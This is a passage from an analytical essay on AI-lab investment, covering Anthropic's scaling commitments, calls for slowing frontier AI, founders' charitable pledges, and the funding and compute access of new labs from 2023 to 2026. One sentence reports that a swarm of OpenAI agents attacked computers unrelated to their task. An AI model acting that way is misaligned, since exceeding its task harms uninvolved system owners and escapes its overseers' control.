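- If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor at or near the same level can make such a case, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

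In a close race with one careless rival, neither promise applies. Anthropic has therefore committed to waiting mainly when it would lose little by doing so. This is partly reasonable, because in Gan's model one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. But an investor who funds a careful lab can't count on it to stay careful when that would mean falling behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

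### Calling for a slowdown while growing

A law could impose limits that companies won't accept alone, so a new lab's influence on governments might matter more than its own restraint. Anthropic's founders wanted regulation from early on. In the 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei contrasted AI with the highly regulated financial industry, which she knew from working at the payments company Stripe.

California, New York and the European Union now expect leading AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its own policy and others like it helped inform these rules. But it admitted in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain much support in the federal government.

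In the 2023 exchange with Karnofsky, the critic predicted that a careful lab that succeeded would oppose any regulation that substantially slowed progress, because it would need to attract investors and staff. Karnofsky replied that a rule affecting every company would not necessarily hurt any one of them, and that large firms in other industries had supported rules that slowed things down.

Amodei's position in 2026 fits Karnofsky's view better. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every frontier lab, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.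 Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In November, he outlined a law that included a limit on how fast AI systems could build better ones, though he still opposed a complete pause.

Meanwhile, Anthropic spent almost four times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as it had in the same period a year earlier. Karpf contrasts Amodei's appeal with the company's preparations for a stock-market listing and its talk of a $30 trillion market, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

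This growth is weak evidence either way about whether Amodei is sincere. A company that would welcome a limit on everyone may still race until there is one, and a company that only wanted to appear responsible could do the same. The company's support for a particular bill that would make it lose its lead would be more informative.

According to Karpf, Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Anthropic has given the case for slowing down a prominent advocate, but this hasn't yet slowed anyone down.

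Amodei's argument also affects how to judge Anthropic's past. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose Anthropic's existence brought every model since 2022 forward by four months. Researchers would have lost four months with weak models but had just as long to study each stronger one before the next arrived. Speeding up in 2026 instead shortens their time with strong models, which Amodei considers far more useful to study. If he is right, Anthropic's founding becomes easier to defend and its current growth harder. However, legislators could also have used the four lost months.

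### Wealth for safety work

A successful lab makes its founders, staff and early investors rich, and some of them want to spend some of their wealth on reducing the risks of AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. At the company's May 2026 valuation, 1% of its shares would be worth $9.65 billion, 80% of which is about $7.7 billion. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants, gave $41 million in 2024. Even a small part of the founders' wealth could greatly increase funding for AI safety, although some of the pledged money will probably go to other causes, such as global health.

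The money is available only if the lab becomes enormously valuable, and by then the lab will already have had most of its effect on the race. The money could also make safety groups less independent. A critic argued in 2026 that groups relying on donations from Anthropic's staff may find it harder to say that Anthropic should face limits, even if no donor ever asks them to keep quiet. The critic compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. Governments and other foundations are also starting to fund AI safety, which would reduce the problem if they gave enough.

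### Was a careful lab worth founding?

Tallinn is unsure whether his investment did good or harm. In the 2025 exchange, he said that when he tried to imagine a world where he had declined to invest in Anthropic, it didn't seem obviously better, though the difference might not have shown yet. His answer makes sense if venture capital firms had been ready to replace him, since the two worlds would then be much alike. It is weaker evidence about whether a world without Anthropic would be better.

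Karnofsky's worry about careful new labs eased after ChatGPT's launch. He later said that the harm from adding one had continued to shrink, though he remained ambivalent. He thought there were so many competitors that any one of them added little pressure, but his critic disputed this.

Anthropic's first investors put in their money in 2021, before ChatGPT, so Karnofsky's earlier concern is more relevant to their decision than his later reassurance, even if he was right about 2023.

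Another defence is that a slower world might also have been less prepared. One supporter of the AI safety community argued that anyone who blames the community for speeding up the labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes. Without that movement, people would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. But the movement did not depend on Anthropic. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, and other researchers could have continued that work at universities, charities and older labs.

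Anthropic argues that much safety research requires frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to a frontier lab, but a weaker reason to found another one. Anthropic's founders had already done safety research at OpenAI, and left because they wanted an organisation devoted entirely to their approach.

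The critic in the exchange with Karnofsky doubted that such an organisation could stay careful. The critic predicted that it would have to give up one safety principle after another, because a company that argues too loudly for slowing down struggles to attract investors and talented staff. Anthropic's move into the lead and its 2026 policy revision both fit this prediction. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

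Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up, but he thinks a leader can also do more to improve its rivals' behaviour. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the speed as well as the safety, and that even the standards Anthropic sets are far too low. Amodei also concedes that a lab can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, though less effectively. This concession weakens the case for Anthropic leading the field more than the case for Anthropic existing.

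Several observations would help to decide between these views:

| Question | Evidence for founding a careful lab | Evidence for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic cause rivals to adopt scaling policies? | Their internal messages cite its policy as the reason | They had drafts before September 2023 |
| Will it accept a costly delay? | It holds back a model while a close rival goes ahead | It waits only when it has a clear lead |
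| How do rivals respond to the 2026 revision? | They publish risk reports of their own | They weaken their promises and cite Anthropic |
| Does its influence slow the race? | It helps to pass a binding speed limit | It resists limits that would cost it its lead |
| Can safety groups criticise their donors? | Groups that want binding limits grow as fast as others | Those groups fall behind as Anthropic wealth becomes the main source of funding |

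Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos may have been costly. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how close its rivals were to a comparable model and how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose.

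## Does the distinction still matter when new labs start with billions?

Anthropic's founders raised $124 million in their first large round in 2021. A team with a similar reputation can now raise about ten times as much. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google, founded Discovery Loop with three other well-known researchers to automate work in machine learning, science and engineering. In December, *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion in an oversubscribed round.

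If one of those investors had declined, another would almost certainly have bought the shares. Founding money for such a team is now about as easy to replace as growth money, so the two may no longer need separate treatment.

### First rounds from 2023 to 2026

None of the five labs in this table had a product on sale when it raised its first round.

| Lab | First round | Valuation | Main investors |
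|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | June 2023, €105 million | About €240 million | Lightspeed (lead) |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024, $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mid-2025, $2 billion | Over $10 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (lead) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026, $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Sequoia, Nvidia, Google, a UK government fund |
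| Discovery Loop | December 2026, $1.2 billion | Not announced | Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures (leads), Alphabet |

The founders had all built their reputations at larger companies. Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta. Mira Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer before she started Thinking Machines, and David Silver of Ineffable had led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI (2025) lists its first-round investors, and *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the valuation. One of them, NFDG, was a fund that SSI co-founder Daniel Gross ran with a partner, so its investment is weak evidence of outside demand.

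Radical Ventures counts more than 40 labs of this type, which it calls NeoLabs, and says they have raised $40 billion. In the latest year they raised roughly seven times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised before ChatGPT, or about $37 billion, which is more than nine-tenths of the total. Radical Ventures has invested in several of these labs and has an interest in making the field look exciting, but the individual rounds leave little doubt about the trend.

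Some first rounds are still closer to Anthropic's in size. In November 2026 the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched the lab Noeri with $110 million from Menlo and Nvidia (Dina, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, 2026). That July, an OpenAI researcher, Miles Wang, was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery company that had no product or name (Dina, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, 2026).

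A successful first round can also lead quickly to a larger one. Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to train AI with less data and computing power, began in late 2025. By October 2026 it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Who still struggles to find a backer?

The founders of these labs come overwhelmingly from frontier labs and leading universities. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 from DeepMind alone. The count leaves out teams that asked for money and didn't get it. Some teams now raise money straight out of a PhD programme, so industry experience is no longer essential, but the universities Radical Ventures names are places like Stanford, Oxford and MIT. A nonprofit lab, or one that won't give investors a say, still has to look elsewhere for money, and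 OpenAI's experience in 2018 suggests it could raise far less than it needs.

The investors are also concentrated, with a few large venture firms and Nvidia appearing in round after round. In a good year, if one declines, another can easily step in. But they watch the same results and talk to the same people, so they may lose interest together, which could leave a lab that seemed to have a dozen possible backers with none.

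Replacing an investor can also leave another lab without funding. Suppose an investor withdraws $50 million from Discovery Loop, and a venture fund that had missed out takes its place. That fund now has $50 million less for its second choice, which must turn to another fund, and so on. The chain ends when someone brings in money from outside AI, or when a lesser-known team finds no backer. Discovery Loop loses nothing in either case, but in the second the investor's choice has still determined whether a lab exists. Investors would probably have thought that lab unpromising, so its absence would usually matter little to the frontier.

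### Inflection and xAI

Founding money can create a company that doesn't last as a frontier competitor. Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. Nine months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Inflection survived and turned to selling AI to businesses, but it stopped trying to build the most capable models.

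If Inflection would not have existed without a particular investor's money, that investor therefore created a frontier contender that lasted about two years. The effect may have lasted longer, because the team went on working on AI at Microsoft. But much of that later work might have happened without Inflection, since Microsoft could have hired the same people elsewhere.

Musk's xAI got further. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model ranked first on an index of AI ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target, and a month later it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

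Investors were willing to fund xAI, but their money did not keep it at the front. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* groups xAI with Google and Meta as companies that can't keep up with the leaders, and asks how labs far smaller than these can hope to compete.

### Has any newer lab reached the frontier?

No lab that opened in 2024 or later is known to have reached the frontier. In October 2026, the top five models on the Artificial Analysis index scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch (2026). Thinking Machines' best model scored 26. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) had described the company's first model as "not the strongest overall model available today" and recommended it mainly as a base for customers to adapt. Reflection AI, which started in March 2024, released its first open model in October and scored 30. Ineffable had released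 nothing, and neither had AMI Labs, which was founded by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and raised $1.03 billion in March.

SSI's work is harder for outsiders to judge because, according to FutureSearch (2026), the lab had published no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026.

FutureSearch counts a lab as having a frontier model if one of its models ranks in the top five, or if reporting and independent experts establish that an unreleased one is as good. This test is strict because it ranks models, not labs. FutureSearch noted that Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places in August 2026, so even the third-best lab would have failed. A looser test still wouldn't have helped Thinking Machines or Reflection, since the open model from Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, scored 46.

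FutureSearch's median forecasts for a first frontier model are April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The medians for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI fall between 2036 and 2039. These dates are very uncertain. SSI's range runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and its median in August was early 2029. FutureSearch expects superhuman AI around 2031, which makes it sceptical of any lab that starts far behind now. Someone who expects today's methods to stall would give labs with other approaches better odds.

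Radical Ventures expects most of these labs to fall short, but thinks that one that reaches the frontier could pay for all the others. If one in 40 gets there, the average lab has a 2.5% chance. That greatly reduces the effect an investor can expect a founding cheque to have on the race, even before allowing for replacement.

A lab might still speed up frontier AI development without training a leading model itself. Discovery Loop says it has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure, and it has begun sharing early results with a few companies. FutureSearch wonders whether Discovery Loop would use automated research to build powerful AI itself or sell it to someone who would. If Anthropic or OpenAI bought a tool from Discovery Loop that made their researchers much faster, the sale could have a large effect on the race.

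### A higher threshold with each generation of models

Outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's training run at several million dollars, so Anthropic's first $124 million could have paid for that run many times over. Discovery Loop has $1.2 billion, nearly ten times as much, but that would last only about 24 days at the rate Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A billion dollars is now enough to hire a team and test its ideas, but to compete with the leaders, the team will have to raise much more, and more again for the next generation of models.

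SSI shows how soon the next threshold can arrive. In July 2025 Sutskever told his staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." A year later Nvidia made an investment that SSI said would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI explained that its research had become worth scaling. FutureSearch puts the investment at $5 billion, compared with $3 billion in all of SSI's earlier rounds.

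SSI didn't need Nvidia's money to survive. It had only about 50 employees, and $3 billion would pay them for many years. But without the later deal, it might have remained a small research group with no means of testing its ideas at full scale, so the deal may have determined whether SSI could compete at the frontier.

#### Could anyone else have supplied the chips?

According to Radical Ventures, guaranteed access to computing power for several years has replaced capital as the main constraint on new labs. These labs typically spend well over half their money on compute, and Nvidia invests in more of them than any venture firm does. Venture firms can replace each other's money within weeks, but they can't promise a lab a place in the queue for Nvidia's next chips.

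Labs may be able to get chips from companies other than Nvidia. SSI had reportedly used Google's chips for its early experiments, so it might have asked Google for more, although Google also needs those chips to train its own models. Reflection rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, at a data centre that xAI built. If Reflection spent all of the $4.6 billion it has raised on that rent, the money would last about two and a half years. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX owns a competing lab. Rented chips can replace a deal like SSI's for a while, but planning a long training run around them would be risky.

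Thinking Machines Lab has a firmer arrangement with Nvidia. In March 2026 it announced that Nvidia had invested in the company and that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting early the next year (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). In September it was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Accel would lead the round, but Nvidia would supply about half the money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

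Thinking Machines seems to have found its later money harder to raise than its first $2 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reports that negotiations at a $50 billion valuation collapsed and that the company opened a new $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation in November. The news item was automatically generated, so the failed talks need better confirmation. If the account is right, investors may have objected only to the price, since $40 billion is still a high valuation for a lab with a mid-ranking model.

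#### Crowded rounds and scarce suppliers

More than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop alongside the venture firms, and the company could have done without almost any one of them. Dean called the round "oversubscribed". He doesn't say how much money the company turned away, but even a small surplus would have been enough to replace almost any single investor. xAI's January 2026 round would still have exceeded its target by $4.5 billion if an investor had withdrawn $500 million.

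If Nvidia had withdrawn from the Thinking Machines round, the lab would have lost about half the money, and its chip supply might have been in doubt. Accel would have been much easier to replace, even if it led the round. A lab with famous founders may have many possible investors for its first billion but very few for the next five billion.

Nvidia's power is limited for two reasons. It profits when more labs buy its chips, so a serious lab has a good chance of getting them. And if Nvidia refused one lab, the chips would go to another customer, quite possibly another AI lab. The refusal could then keep one competitor from the frontier without reducing the number of models the field trains.

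Even a decisive chip deal may have little effect per dollar. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $5 billion deal raises a lab's chance of reaching the frontier by 20 percentage points, and that there is a 50% chance another supplier would have made the same deal. If the lab's arrival would bring the frontier forward by four months, as in the earlier worked example, the deal's expected effect is 12 days. That equals the existence effect of the $50 million founding cheque in that example, but takes 100 times the money. Per dollar, the deal's effect is only about a third larger than the ordinary growth cheque's. A small investor would still have more influence by funding new labs that nobody else wants to fund, while a company in Nvidia's position can have a large effect with a single decision.

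### Did the early labs create today's market?

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion doesn't show that Anthropic's founders could have raised $124 million from any investor they asked, because today's investors have seen what happened to Anthropic. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that venture capitalists cite when they decide to back a new lab. Founders always have to explain how a new team could reach the frontier, and they can now point to two that did.

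If the first cheques helped create those examples, they also helped create the supply of money that now makes such cheques look unnecessary. In that case, the labs that raised billions after 2023 are a poor comparison for Anthropic, because its success may have helped them raise the money. Tallinn's argument that venture firms had funded other companies started by former OpenAI staff has the same weakness, in addition to the problem of dates.

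Judging Anthropic's first round by today's funding conditions could greatly understate the effect of the lead investor's cheque. Suppose there was a 90% chance in 2021 that someone else would have led the round in time, and a 99% chance that someone would do so for a similar team today. Applying today's figure to 2021 would put the chance that the cheque was decisive at 1% instead of 10%, and so understate its expected effect tenfold.

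#### Timing of the boom

ChatGPT's success did not immediately open the market to new labs. Radical Ventures says that after ChatGPT the frontier looked largely settled, because training cost so much and the biggest technology companies had each chosen a partner. By its count, venture funding for AI model companies outside the frontier labs stayed below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024, then took off with SSI. (Inflection's round in 2023 was larger than that on its own, so Radical Ventures must have classed Inflection as a frontier lab or left it out.)

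This delay fits the idea that investors were waiting for proof that a second team could catch up. SSI raised its first billion six months after Anthropic's Claude 3 had roughly matched GPT-4. Anthropic was also a closer precedent for SSI than OpenAI was, because Anthropic's founders had left a leading lab and caught up with it. But a simpler explanation for the timing is that Sutskever didn't leave OpenAI until May 2024, and few other people could have raised a billion dollars with so little to show. Investors also tend to cite whichever successful company best supports a decision they already want to make.

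#### Would the money have come anyway?

The alternative explanation is that better models and rising revenue drew investors into AI, and would have done so whichever companies had built the models. Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers and customers would have been at OpenAI or Google, whose products would have improved and earned more, and that would also have attracted investors.

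This explains the money for AI in general better than the money for new teams. If only Google and a few other giants had succeeded, investors could have bought their shares, or shares in Nvidia, and concluded that start-ups had no chance. Investors needed evidence that a new company could win. OpenAI alone might have been enough, and xAI and DeepSeek later provided further examples. So Anthropic may have brought the boom forward by some months without being necessary to it. Without either Anthropic or OpenAI, the boom would probably have come much later.

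Investment memos from 2024 would help settle how much Anthropic mattered. If venture firms compared SSI and its successors mainly with Anthropic, and offered new labs better terms after good news about Anthropic in particular, its example probably influenced them a lot. If the terms improved just as much after strong results from Google or Nvidia, the general growth of AI is a better explanation.

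The cause of the boom matters less for someone deciding whether to invest now. Discovery Loop had other willing investors in 2026, whatever their reasons. But investors' willingness depends on examples, so it could fade. If several of the 40 new labs run out of money while far from the frontier, investors may decide that Anthropic was an exception, and an equally talented team starting in 2028 might have trouble finding even one backer.
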